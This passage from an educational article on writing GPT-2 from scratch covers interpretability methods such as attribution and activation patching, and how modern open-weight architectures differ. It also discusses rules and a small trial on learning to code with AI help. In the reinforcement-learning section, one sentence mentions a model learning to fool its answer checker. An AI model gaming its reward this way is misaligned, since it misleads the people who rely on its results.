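The method measures only a head's direct contribution. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists effects it misses besides the rescaling. Later heads can amplify or cancel what an early head wrote, and later MLPs can turn it into something that favours the answer. An early head can therefore be essential even if its share is zero.

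Attribution is best at finding where a computation ends. In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025), layer 9 contributes most toward the correct answer, while head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11 (counting from zero) consistently contribute against it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same attribution method to two newer models, Qwen and SmolLM3, on a task with two possible labels. In Qwen, 14 heads account for half of the direct effect and 46 for 80%. In SmolLM3, the numbers are 8 and 45.

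Such counts depend on how researchers treat the shares that oppose a prediction. For *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture but no biases, and split it into 46,080 components, each a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. For a typical prediction, the opposing shares add up to about 20 times the net result. The prediction rests on thousands of components if those shares count as part of the explanation, but 53 components carry 90% of the net result.

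The second count depends partly on definition, because it excludes thousands of positive shares on the grounds that negative ones cancel them. In a more convincing test, Oskin kept only eight components at the position that makes the prediction and set the others there to zero. The model still produced the same token, which it never did with eight random components in 115 predictions. But the earlier positions kept all their components, so the test doesn't show that eight are enough for the whole computation.

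### Where a head looks and what it copies

Efficient code also hides what an individual head does. With separate matrices for each head and the biases left out, a head's calculation takes two lines:

```
A = softmax(mask(x · W_Q · transpose(W_K) · transpose(x) / 8))
output = A · x · W_V · W_O
```

The matrices only matter in pairs. W_Q · transpose(W_K) determines where the head looks, and W_V · W_O determines what it copies from there. Each product is 768 × 768 but has a rank of at most 64, so a head can pass on at most 64 independent numbers per token. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K changes nothing, which means that a query vector has no meaning apart from the keys it is compared with. (Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so in their formulas the products appear in the opposite order.)

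In an attention head, the value bias adds the same vector to the head's output whatever the attention pattern, because each row of the attention matrix A sums to 1. The key bias adds the same number to every score in a row, which doesn't change the softmax output. GPT-2 small's 9,216 key biases therefore have no effect on the model's output, which a learner can confirm by setting them to zero.

#### Reading the circuits as tables of tokens

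In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, both pairs can be written in terms of tokens. The query-key circuit is W_E · W_Q · transpose(W_K) · transpose(W_E), a table that scores how strongly each token attends to each earlier token. The output-value circuit is W_E · W_V · W_O · W_U, where W_U is the output matrix. This table shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, which is too many to read, but searching for the largest is informative.

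Elhage and colleagues found many patterns of the form "keep … in → mind", where a head at "in" attends back to "keep" and makes "mind" more likely as the next token. The head's two circuits also explain some odd mistakes. The query-key circuit connects "keep" with "in" and "at", and the output-value circuit connects "keep" with "mind" and "bay", but neither connects "in" with "mind". A head that handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

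Without any layers, the logits are W_E · W_U, so the model can only predict a token from the one before it. Weight tying makes this product symmetric in GPT-2, so it gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", and the layers have to correct for that.

#### Two heads working together

Two attention layers can continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed the current token last time, which one layer can't do. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", the name has already appeared once, and the text has just reached "D" again. At the earlier "urs", a head in the first layer attended to the previous token and recorded that it was "D". A head in the second layer uses this record in its keys, so its query at the new "D" matches the earlier "urs", and the head raises the logit for "urs". Elhage and colleagues call this second head an induction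 head. It also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so memorised common phrases can't explain it.

They later found a bug in their own analysis code. It used a matrix shortcut that is valid for some calculations but not for measuring how strongly heads feed into each other. The corrected diagram still showed the link to the previous-token head, but it also showed that two of the induction heads relied on another head that attends to the last several tokens. The model itself was fine, so checking that its output was fluent would not have caught the bug.

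The mathematics is clean because it leaves out MLPs, biases and layer norm. In GPT-2, even the first layer's heads receive position embeddings as well as token embeddings, and later heads also receive the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues say they had made little progress with MLPs, which contain most of a layer's weights. But researchers still apply the output-value idea to individual heads in complete models. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that solves a grid puzzle. One of the model's heads attends to the digits already placed in certain columns and lowers the logits for using them again in the same column.

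### Setting the weights by hand

The forward pass does the same arithmetic whatever its weights are, so a learner can code attention correctly and still have little idea what an attention head could do. Anthropic's companion exercises on its Transformer Circuits Thread address this gap by having the learner choose the weights.

The first exercise has a residual stream of 16 numbers, heads of 4 numbers, and two heads in successive layers that both attend to the previous token. The learner has to make the pair carry some information from two tokens back. One solution is:

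- The first head's W_V selects numbers 0 to 3, and its W_O writes them to places 8 to 11. Each position now has four numbers from the token before it.
- The second head's W_V selects numbers 4, 5, 6 and 8, and its W_O writes them to places 12 to 15.

Number 8 at the previous token came from the token before that, so place 15 now holds a number from two tokens back. The heads use seven of their eight channels for the previous token and one for the token before it. Someone looking only at the attention weights could easily miss this transfer from two tokens back, because no head ever attended that far.

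In the second exercise, the learner builds an induction head using position embeddings. These are made of sines and cosines, and each sine-cosine pair can be pictured as a clock hand. If the hand moves 30° per token, position 4 is at 120°. When a token repeats, the first head attends to its earlier occurrence, say at position 4, and copies that position's embedding. The second head's query matrix rotates the hand by 30° to 150°, which is position 5, where the token that followed the earlier occurrence is. Each position's score is the cosine of the angle between its hand and the rotated one, so position 5 scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. The hand returns to the same angle every 12 tokens, so a real head needs several hands that turn at different speeds.

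The third exercise builds an induction head from a previous-token head, as in the "Dursley" example. This construction also works in models that don't add positions to the residual stream.

Some experts have found such exercises useful for checking that they understood a mechanism down to individual parameters, though their reports don't measure what beginners learn. The exercises do give practice in working out weights that would produce a given behaviour, which loading OpenAI's weights can't.

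### Activation patching

Direct logit attribution analyzes a single run of the model. Activation patching changes a run, so it can also find components that affect the output only through later layers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the saved one. If the logits shift from " Rome" towards " Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about where something is, so patching the parts of the model that process only those shared features should make no difference.

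*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports the effect as a fraction:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. The clean run gives the answer of interest, the corrupted run gives the other answer, and the patched run is the corrupted run with a clean activation copied in. If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the patch has restored 3/5, or 60%, of the behaviour.

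#### Choosing what to overwrite

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains patching as two prompts and three forward passes. The idea needs no more than that. The harder part is choosing the activation, and here it helps to know what each array in the forward pass contains. For a prompt of five tokens in GPT-2 small, the main choices are:

| Question | Array in each layer | What to overwrite | Runs to try everything |
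|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the information at this stage? | Residual stream, 5 × 768 | One row | 60 |
| Does an MLP add it? | MLP output, 5 × 768 | One row | 60 |
| Does a head bring it here? | Head results, 5 × 12 × 64 | 64 numbers at one position | 720 |
| Does it matter where a head looks? | Attention weights, 12 × 5 × 5 | One 5 × 5 block | 144 |

The first two arrays have the same shape, but overwriting them tests different things. In `x = x + mlp(...)`, overwriting `x` replaces everything that the embeddings and all layers so far have put at that position, while overwriting the MLP's output replaces only what that MLP adds. A researcher who patches the residual stream after layer 6 and gets a large effect has found where the information is, but layer 2 may have put it there. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) covers this in its checklist for reviewing patching experiments,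 which includes checking whether the patched component matches the causal claim.

Copying activations between prompts can also go wrong when the prompts differ in length. "The Eiffel Tower is in" has one more word than "The Colosseum is in", so copying by position number would put one word's activation where another's belongs. Using prompts with the same number of tokens avoids this.

The forward pass also implies several results that a learner can use to test patching code:

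- Patching a position before the first difference between the prompts has no effect. The causal mask makes its activations identical in both runs.
- Patching every position of the residual stream at once, at any layer, reproduces the other run's logits exactly.
- After the last layer, only the final position can affect the next token.

The same reasoning helps in judging published results. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* studies models that classify elliptic curves, a type of equation from number theory, using one input for each prime number. Patching the first layer shows that the primes 31, 13 and 19 matter most, but they don't have the highest attention weights, which is a reason not to treat those weights as a measure of importance. In the second layer, the whole effect of patching is at one special position. This result is guaranteed if the model computes its answer from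 that position and the patch comes after the last attention step.

#### Restoring and breaking

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which are necessary for it. The results can differ. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects both words raises "Prize". Restoring only the head's output in a run on random words doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, but corrupting only that output in a clean run destroys the prediction.

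When either of two components is enough, the pattern reverses, so restoring one works and breaking one changes little. In GPT-2 small, for example, when researchers disable a head that copies the right name in sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", other heads that had contributed little partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which such backups made up for about 70% of the loss. A learner who tried only patches that break components might greatly underestimate the original head's importance.

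Path patching narrows the test to a single connection. To find out whether head A affects head B directly, the researcher changes A's output only in the input to B. B's input is a sum, so this only requires subtracting A's old vector and adding the new one. The residual stream stays unchanged for everything else.

### How much architecture different research needs

Circuit analysis, which tries to identify the components behind a behaviour and how they connect, uses nearly everything in this section. It also depends on details that are easy to overlook. Oskin left out the Pythia models because in each layer their attention and MLP take the same input, which isn't so in GPT-2. Anyone who missed this would trace connections from a layer's attention to its MLP that don't exist in Pythia.

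Reading connections directly from a transformer's weights requires knowing how the model is built. The dot product of one neuron's output vector and a later neuron's input vector gives a "virtual weight", the strength of the direct link between them. A 2026 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains why virtual weights are hard to use. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and even units that respond to fewer unrelated things have to share the residual stream's limited dimensions. Some large virtual weights may therefore reflect this sharing more than a useful connection.

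Linear probes and steering vectors need less. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, for example to tell from the 768 numbers at one position whether a statement is true. A steering vector is something the researcher adds to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour, often the average activation on happy prompts minus the average on sad ones. Neither requires understanding individual heads, but the researcher still has to choose a layer and a position, and a few facts about the forward pass prevent wasted work:

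- The causal mask means that a probe at one word can't find anything that depends on later words.
- Layer norm divides by the spread of the vector, so adding a vector of length 10 changes a lot when the residual stream has length 20 and very little when it has length 200.
- Baroni and colleagues note that the first position in GPT-2 has an unusually large spread, so it could dominate an average taken over all positions.

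The boundary isn't strict, since *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses direct logit attribution for steering and splits each head's contribution by the earlier token it came from.

Studying the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers requires the least knowledge of transformer internals. A researcher can delete one sentence, have the model continue from that point many times, and count how often the answer changes. This takes a text-generating loop and some statistics, but no work with queries or keys. The method is justified because, with fixed weights, the text so far determines every activation, so restarting from the same text puts the model back in the same state, apart from rounding. It can't reveal computation that the model doesn't write down, so researchers have to study that through the activations.

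Preferences among these methods have shifted since 2021. Nanda, a co-author of the Anthropic framework, now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that the team has moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, using measurable tasks to check progress. It recommends trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's reasoning first, and moving to more complex methods only if those fail. A researcher who follows this advice will often solve a problem before needing to know what any single head does. Detailed circuit analysis continued in 2026 in work like Oskin's, and people who do it will use far more of what they learned from writing the model.

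## How GPT-2 differs from current models

OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, and parts of its forward pass are now obsolete. But the forward pass in current open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, still follows the same outline. Training has changed far more, and the exercise covers only its first stage.

Raschka compared GPT-2 with recent models from DeepSeek, Meta and others, and remarked on how similar their structure still is. Nobody outside the companies can make the same comparison for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their details are proprietary (Raschka, 2026, *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures*). It is a plausible guess that the strongest models also resemble GPT-2.

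### Five changes to the forward pass

Llama is Meta's series of open-weight models. Raschka's *Converting a From-Scratch GPT Architecture to Llama 2* shows much of the GPT-2 code as comments above its replacement, so readers can count the lines that three of the changes affect. The counts below exclude blank lines and comments.

#### Rotary positions

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, leaves the residual stream alone and rotates the queries and keys inside each attention head. It treats the 64 numbers of a query as 32 pairs, each a point on a plane, and turns pair k at position i by the angle

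i / Θ^((2k − 2)/d)

where d is the size of the head and Θ is a constant, often 10,000. The first pair turns by one radian (about 57°) per token and the last by less than a hundredth of a degree. The values stay as they are.

The dot product of two rotated vectors depends on the angle between them, so position affects an attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. Suppose a pair of coordinates turns 30° per token, and the query and key both start as (1, 0). At positions 5 and 3 they point to 150° and 90°, and their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 it is also 0.5. GPT-2's position table does not guarantee this property, and it has no row for a 1,025th token.

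RoPE dates from 2021 and became common after Llama used it in 2023. In Raschka's code it adds 24 lines, deletes three and edits one. The easiest mistake is to mix up how the numbers are paired. CS336 pairs neighbouring numbers, whereas Raschka's code pairs the first number with the 33rd, the second with the 34th, and so on. Either layout works if the model was trained with it, but weights trained with one layout give wrong scores with the other, without an error message.

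RoPE also complicates the analysis of attention heads. In GPT-2, the product of W_Q and the transpose of W_K determines which tokens a head attends to. RoPE inserts a rotation between the two matrices, so a head has a different product for each distance between tokens.

#### RMSNorm

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square. Unlike layer norm, it doesn't subtract the mean or add β:

RMSNorm(x) = γ · x / √(mean of x² + ε)

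RMSNorm turns the vector (2, 2, 3) into (0.84, 0.84, 1.26), whereas layer norm turns it into (−0.707, −0.707, 1.414). Developers prefer RMSNorm because it takes one average over the vector instead of two, which requires less computation and reduces communication on graphics processors. The class shrinks from 11 lines to 10. RMSNorm still includes the division that makes direct logit attribution inexact.

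CS336 has students convert RMSNorm's input to 32-bit numbers before squaring it, because the squares can overflow. In the 16-bit format float16, this happens with any number of 256 or more. *From Scratch to Scale* (Raschka, 2026) points out that Google's Gemma models store the scale weight γ as an offset from 1, so the code has to multiply by 1 + γ. A learner who loads Gemma's weights into a standard RMSNorm would multiply by γ alone, which started training at 0.

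#### Gated MLPs

GPT-2's MLP has two matrices with a GELU between them. The usual replacement, SwiGLU, has three:

MLP(x) = (SiLU(xW_gate) · xW_in) W_out

The dot multiplies the two vectors number by number. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve much like GELU. If the gate's number is 2, SiLU gives 1.76, and a 3 from the other matrix becomes 5.28. If the gate's number is −4, SiLU gives −0.07, and the same 3 becomes about −0.2.

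The third matrix doesn't have to make the model larger. CS336 sets the inner width to 8/3 of the model's width, instead of 4 times that width. For GPT-2 small's width of 768, the inner width is 2,048, and the three 768 × 2,048 matrices have 4,718,592 weights in total, the same as GPT-2's two matrices.

The case for gating is mostly experimental. Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU in 2020, found that it beat ungated MLPs at language modelling but offered no explanation, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence" (quoted in CS336). Raschka, in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, argues that gating helps because the extra multiplication makes the MLP more expressive. He thinks SiLU itself replaced GELU mainly because it takes slightly less compute. The code for the MLP and its activation function goes from 18 lines to 17.

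#### Grouped-query attention

Running the whole text through the model again for every new token wastes computation, because the causal mask ensures that the keys and values of earlier tokens never change. Faster programs store these in a KV cache and compute keys and values only for the new token. For GPT-2 small, the cache holds a key and a value of 768 numbers per token in each of 12 layers, which is 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 numbers per token. At the full context length of 1,024 tokens, the cache takes 38 MB in a 16-bit format.

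The key-value cache grows with every layer, head and token. Grouped-query attention shrinks it by having several query heads share one key head and one value head. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a small model from October 2026, Domyn Edge, in which 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads, so the cache is a quarter of the size it would be if each query head had its own, as in GPT-2. In the gpt-oss models of 2025, OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, 64 query heads share 8, according to a lecture from Oakland University, which reduces the cache to an eighth.

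| Model | Parameters | Query heads | Key-value heads | Numbers stored per token | Without grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 12 | 18,432 | 18,432 |
| gpt-oss-20b | about 20 billion | 64 | 8 | 24,576 | 196,608 |
| Domyn Edge | 3.93 billion | 32 | 8 | 73,728 | 294,912 |

gpt-oss-20b has well over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but stores only a third more numbers per token. For Domyn Edge, the saving decides what hardware can run it. Twelve of its layers attend to the whole text, which can be 262,144 tokens long. In a 16-bit format, the cache for those layers takes 26 GB at that length, and without grouping it would take 103 GB. The weights take 8 GB.

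Grouping also saves time, because the chip has to load the cache from memory for every new token. In *GQA* (2023), Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues converted a large Google model by averaging the key and value matrices within each group, then training it further with 5% of its original compute. The time per example fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score on seven tasks went from 47.2 to 47.1. With a single key-value head shared by all query heads, the time was 0.24 seconds and the score 46.6. Unlike GPT-2, the model had a separate encoder. *GQA* also doesn't compare the converted model with a grouped model trained from scratch. In tests by DeepSeek, which Raschka describes, grouping did lower quality.

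Grouped-query attention takes two new lines of code, which repeat each key and value head for the query heads that share it, and new sizes or settings in about six existing lines. The copies must be in the right order. With 32 query heads and 8 key heads, the first four query heads should all get the first key head. PyTorch's `repeat_interleave` does this, while `repeat` gives the second query head the second key head. Both return arrays of the same shape, so using the wrong one doesn't cause a shape error.

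#### Mixture-of-experts layers

GPT-2 sends every token through the same MLP in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small matrix, the router, that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the highest-scoring experts. If it runs two experts with scores of 3 and 2, softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's.

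Mixture-of-experts layers let developers add parameters, which give a model more room to store knowledge, without adding much computation per token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In each of its mixture-of-experts layers, a router selects eight of 256 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token.

A simple mixture-of-experts layer that loops over the experts takes about 15 lines of code, and the experts can be the gated MLPs the learner has already written. Training it is harder, because the router can send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest almost untrained. An efficient version has to spread the experts over several chips.

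All five changes together come to about 75 new or edited lines. The token embeddings, causal mask, softmax and residual additions carry over.

### Where the resemblance ends

The architecture is less settled than a line count suggests. *Attention Mechanism Distribution* classifies the 138 entries in Raschka's gallery, some of which are versions of the same model. Grouped-query attention and its close relatives appear in 96 entries. Latent attention, which stores a compressed form of the keys and values, appears in 36. Only four entries, including GPT-2 itself, mainly use GPT-2's kind of attention. In 32 entries, some or all of the ordinary attention layers are replaced by recurrent or linear-attention layers, which are unlike anything a learner meets in implementing GPT-2.

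Some models released in the second half of 2026 change parts of the architecture that the exercise treats as fixed. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice for each token. Tencent's Hy4 has four residual streams instead of one, so splitting the final vector into one contribution per head takes more than simple addition. But a 33-billion-parameter coding model from October 2026 still uses the simpler design, with 52 Llama-style layers, grouped-query attention and RoPE. Anyone who had made the changes above to GPT-2 could read its code.

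### What the exercise leaves out

The exercise's omissions about training are a stronger argument against it than the differences in architecture. GPT-2 only continues text. Companies turn a model like that into an assistant through post-training, which usually begins with fine-tuning on example conversations. This may not change the forward pass at all, in which case comparing the code of the old and new versions would reveal almost nothing about how they differ. For example, GLM-5.1 kept the architecture of GLM-5 and improved mainly through post-training, and Fireworks post-trained Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, to reason more briefly.

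Models that reason before answering also go through reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a text with the correct next tokens. The model writes several attempts at a problem and a program checks the answers. One simple method gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, then subtracts the average, which is 0.25 if two of eight attempts are right. The loss then multiplies the usual −ln p of every token by 0.75 in the right attempts and by −0.25 in the wrong ones, so training makes the right attempts more likely. A learner who has written a cross-entropy loss will recognise most of this formula, but they won't have seen how the reward can go wrong, such as when a model learns to fool the checker. Such failures are more central to current safety research than anything in GPT-2's forward pass.

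The exercise also doesn't involve spreading computation over many chips. Training with Adam in 32-bit numbers takes 16 bytes per weight, so DeepSeek V3 would need 10.7 TB of memory before counting activations, enough to fill 135 graphics processors with 80 GB each. The program has to divide the weights and data among the processors and keep exchanging results between them. Most companies don't publish their code for this. Raschka advises writing small models from scratch first, then using libraries on a few graphics processors, and only then studying the public code behind models such as OLMo 3 and SmolLM3.

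Some courses now go beyond pretraining. In the nanochat case study by van Duijn and colleagues, students train a tokenizer and a model, fine-tune the model into a chatbot, and deploy it. Raschka covers reinforcement learning in a second book, which starts from the open-weight model Qwen3. The book's publisher, Manning, tells readers who are new to model design to begin with GPT-2.

### Keeping GPT-2 or building something newer

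Raschka favours GPT-2 because he thinks it is simple enough to understand, without a layer of optimisation tricks, and that people appreciate those tricks more once they know what problems they solve. He sells a book built around GPT-2, so he isn't neutral, but the small number of lines that change between GPT-2 and current models supports his argument. He wrote his version of Qwen3 by starting from his GPT-2 code.

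People also choose GPT-2 because it is small and has published weights, but this is less of an advantage than it used to be. The version of SmolLM2 that galopy trained has 135 million parameters, barely more than GPT-2 small, and it also has published weights and modern components. The existing research on GPT-2 is harder to replace. Learners can test their own tools by trying to reproduce known results about particular heads in GPT-2 small.

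CS336 instead has students build a modern variant from the start. It includes RoPE, RMSNorm and gated MLPs, and drops the biases, but keeps ordinary multi-head attention and a single MLP per layer. The assignment has no step for loading published weights, but it could, because the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has the same components. Its settings, reproduced in SDSU lecture notes, list 32 attention heads, 32 key-value heads and no biases. However, its weights take up 13 GB in a 16-bit format, which is a lot for an implementation check that takes seconds with GPT-2.

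The remaining option is to rebuild a recent open-weight model. Raschka does this regularly, partly because companies' technical reports have become less detailed, while working code, he says, "doesn't lie". He starts with the report and the model's settings file, which often shows the main changes. In Llama 2's file, for example, `hidden_act: silu` gives the activation function, and the equal numbers of attention and key-value heads show that the model doesn't use grouped-query attention. He then adapts the code of the most similar model he has already written and checks whether it produces coherent text.

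If it doesn't, he makes a small version with random weights and compares it layer by layer with Hugging Face's implementation, reading that code for details the report left out. Once every layer matches, he loads the real weights and checks that both programs generate the same text.

Learners have used similar methods. In *GPT-OSS Inference from Scratch*, a blogger who had already rebuilt two versions of Qwen3 explains only what gpt-oss-20b does differently. galopy built GPT-2 first and then SmolLM2. galopy understood how queries, keys and values worked in code, but didn't see why they worked together until writing a KV cache, when it "finally clicked". Most versions of the GPT-2 exercise leave out the KV cache. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a modern addition can also help someone understand the older model.

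Raschka says he could automate parts of his method, but he still does most of it by hand because he considers working through a few models this way one of the best exercises for learning how they work.

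## Finishing the exercise without learning from it

A learner can finish with a working GPT-2 and still be unable to explain why the causal mask comes before the softmax. Matching OpenAI's logits shows that the code is right, even if the learner typed along with a video, copied a solution, changed the code until the tests passed, or had an AI write it.

### Copying and guessing

Karpathy's video shows every line of a small GPT, so a viewer can copy the code without making any of the decisions behind it. Hobbhahn's rule of attempting each part before looking at anyone else's code guards against this. After a failed attempt, the viewer comes to the video with a specific question, such as why Karpathy transposes two axes that they did not transpose. Hobbhahn calls his rules soft because nobody enforces them.

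Copying is even easier when the notebook includes solutions, as ARENA's does. Nanda forbids copying and pasting in his template notebook. Stanford tells students not to look at existing code at all, on the grounds that the handouts contain everything they need (Stanford CS336, 2024). Stanford's rule is better, because a learner can obey Nanda's by retyping the solution. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) compared nine programmers who pasted AI-written code with nine who retyped it, and found no notable difference in their scores on a later quiz. The groups were tiny and the programmers chose which to do, but the result doesn't support the idea that typing alone teaches anything.

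Supplied tests also let a learner take the shortcut of rearranging code until the shapes fit. Suppose a learner is writing one attention head for a text of 10 tokens, so the queries, keys and values are 10 × 64 arrays. Multiplying the queries by the keys raises a shape error. Transposing the keys fixes it, but so does transposing the queries, which gives a 64 × 64 array of scores instead of a 10 × 10 one. That array can't multiply the values from the left, so the learner moves it to the right, and the code returns a 10 × 64 array, the shape a head should produce. But this code scores the 64 vector dimensions against each other and mixes them within each token, instead of comparing tokens with one another.

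A test that compares values with a reference would reject this code, but the learner can keep guessing. If four steps have two options each, such as which array to transpose or which axis the softmax runs along, there are only 16 combinations, and each test takes about a second. The learner ends up knowing which combination passes but may not know why. CS336 forbids students to edit the test files, but this doesn't prevent guessing. Its students also start from an empty folder, design their own functions, and connect them to the tests through a small adapter file. This helps more because it leaves fewer blanks to fill by trial and error. People who work from a template can write down the shape they expect, and why, before each run.

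### What CS336 and Nanda allow

Having an AI write the code removes even the guessing. CS336's policy on this has become stricter each year:

| Year | Asking questions | Autocomplete | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Allowed for concepts and low-level programming, but not for solving the problem directly | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2025 | Same | Students "strongly" encouraged to turn it off | Not mentioned |
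| 2026 | Allowed for concepts and for documentation, such as how to call a function | Banned for implementation | Banned for implementation; for other uses, they must have the course's instruction file |

The 2024 rule was one sentence and assumed students would have to ask for an answer, but autocomplete offers one before they ask. Stanford CS336 (2025) reported that autocomplete made it much harder to engage deeply with the material, and students later told the staff that turning it off had helped. The 2026 handout begins its policy with the admission that "AI can solve many parts of the assignments fully autonomously".

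The 2026 rules aren't entirely consistent. The handout bans autocomplete for implementation, but a few lines later only encourages students to disable it. The course's web page still has the milder wording from 2025, along with a link to a separate policy.

Stanford CS336's instruction file, *AI Agent Guidelines for CS336 at Stanford* (2026), asks AI agents to behave like teaching assistants. Agents may explain concepts and error messages, review a student's code in general terms, and suggest checks. They may not write Python or pseudocode, edit files, run commands, or point students to other people's implementations. Students who use a chatbot instead of an agent have to paste the instructions into it. *AI Agent Guidelines* (1cg, 2026), a sample file from classes outside Stanford, has nearly the same headings.

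In one of the file's sample conversations, a student reports that their causal mask seems wrong and training blows up. The agent asks what the student has tried, then suggests checking whether the mask is applied before the softmax, whether its shape fits the scores, and whether masked scores are set to a very negative number rather than zero. It also suggests printing the scores for a three-token text before and after masking. The student still has to run the test and read the numbers, but the agent has already done much of the diagnosis by narrowing the search to three likely mistakes. A stricter teacher might have suggested only printing the scores.

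In another sample, a student asks how to speed up a slow tokenizer, and the agent wrongly talks about batch sizes and communication between graphics processors, which is presumably the answer to a different question. The larger weakness is that the file only works if students use it, and they can open a second chatbot without it.

In his 2025 advice to newcomers, Nanda recommends using language models throughout the learning process and thinks that anyone who doesn't make them a core part of their research coding is making a mistake. He saw the researchers he mentors improve a lot over about six months and attributes much of that to better models. He is happy for learners to get plenty of AI help when coding interpretability techniques, as long as they can explain the core of each technique correctly afterwards.

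But Nanda still wants people to code GPT-2 themselves, and he suggests using AI to fill in background such as PyTorch basics, which CS336 also allows. The remaining disagreement arises because Stanford is teaching people to build language models, whereas Nanda wants them to start research within a month.

In a footnote, Nanda passes on a suggestion from a researcher he used to mentor that people who find ARENA's notebook too hard can ask GPT-5 to write exercises for them, such as a Python script with empty functions and good tests. The learner still does the exercises, but has to trust that the tests are right. With GPT-2, they can always compare the finished model with the original. As with any tests, learners can also pass the generated ones by guessing.

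### A trial of learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin ran their trial at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for over a year but had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program works on other tasks while it waits for one to finish. They gave 26 of the programmers, chosen at random, a chat assistant running GPT-4o that could read their code and write a complete solution on request. The other 26 worked without AI. Both groups had written instructions and web search.

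Participants had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every second while other functions ran, then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

The group without AI scored 4.15 points higher, or 15% of the total, though the paper reports 17% and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 67% and 50%. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a random person who worked without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All of them completed the second task, while four people in the other group didn't.

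The gap was widest on debugging questions. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, and the median AI user ran into only one. Some of the errors were typos, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, such as passing it the result of calling a function instead of the function itself. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by resolving these errors themselves. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it separately.

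The AI users differed greatly among themselves. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of them into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
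| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. CS336's rules allow roughly what the last row describes. They forbid agents from supplying fixes, which is what the lowest-scoring group used AI for.

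Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison doesn't show cause and effect, so asking about concepts may not protect everyone who does it. Nobody assigned people to these groups, and those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. Shen and Tamkin mention earlier work by Poitras and colleagues, in which students with weaker coding skills were more likely to ask AI for help. The highest average comes from only two people.

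#### How far the results carry over

The Trio tasks resemble a transformer notebook in that participants already knew Python, got starter code and a short explanation, and had to use unfamiliar concepts right away. But they spent at most 35 minutes on the tasks, whereas Hobbhahn estimates five to ten hours for attention and a transformer block alone. They also received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as possible. Someone who has chosen to learn how GPT-2 works has more reason to slow down and ask questions, unless they are trying to keep up with a course.

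Many Trio mistakes produce an error message, so participants in the trial who worked without AI had to deal with them. A softmax along the wrong axis produces no message, so someone who writes GPT-2 by hand but never compares it with a reference implementation could miss much of the debugging that seems to have helped those participants.

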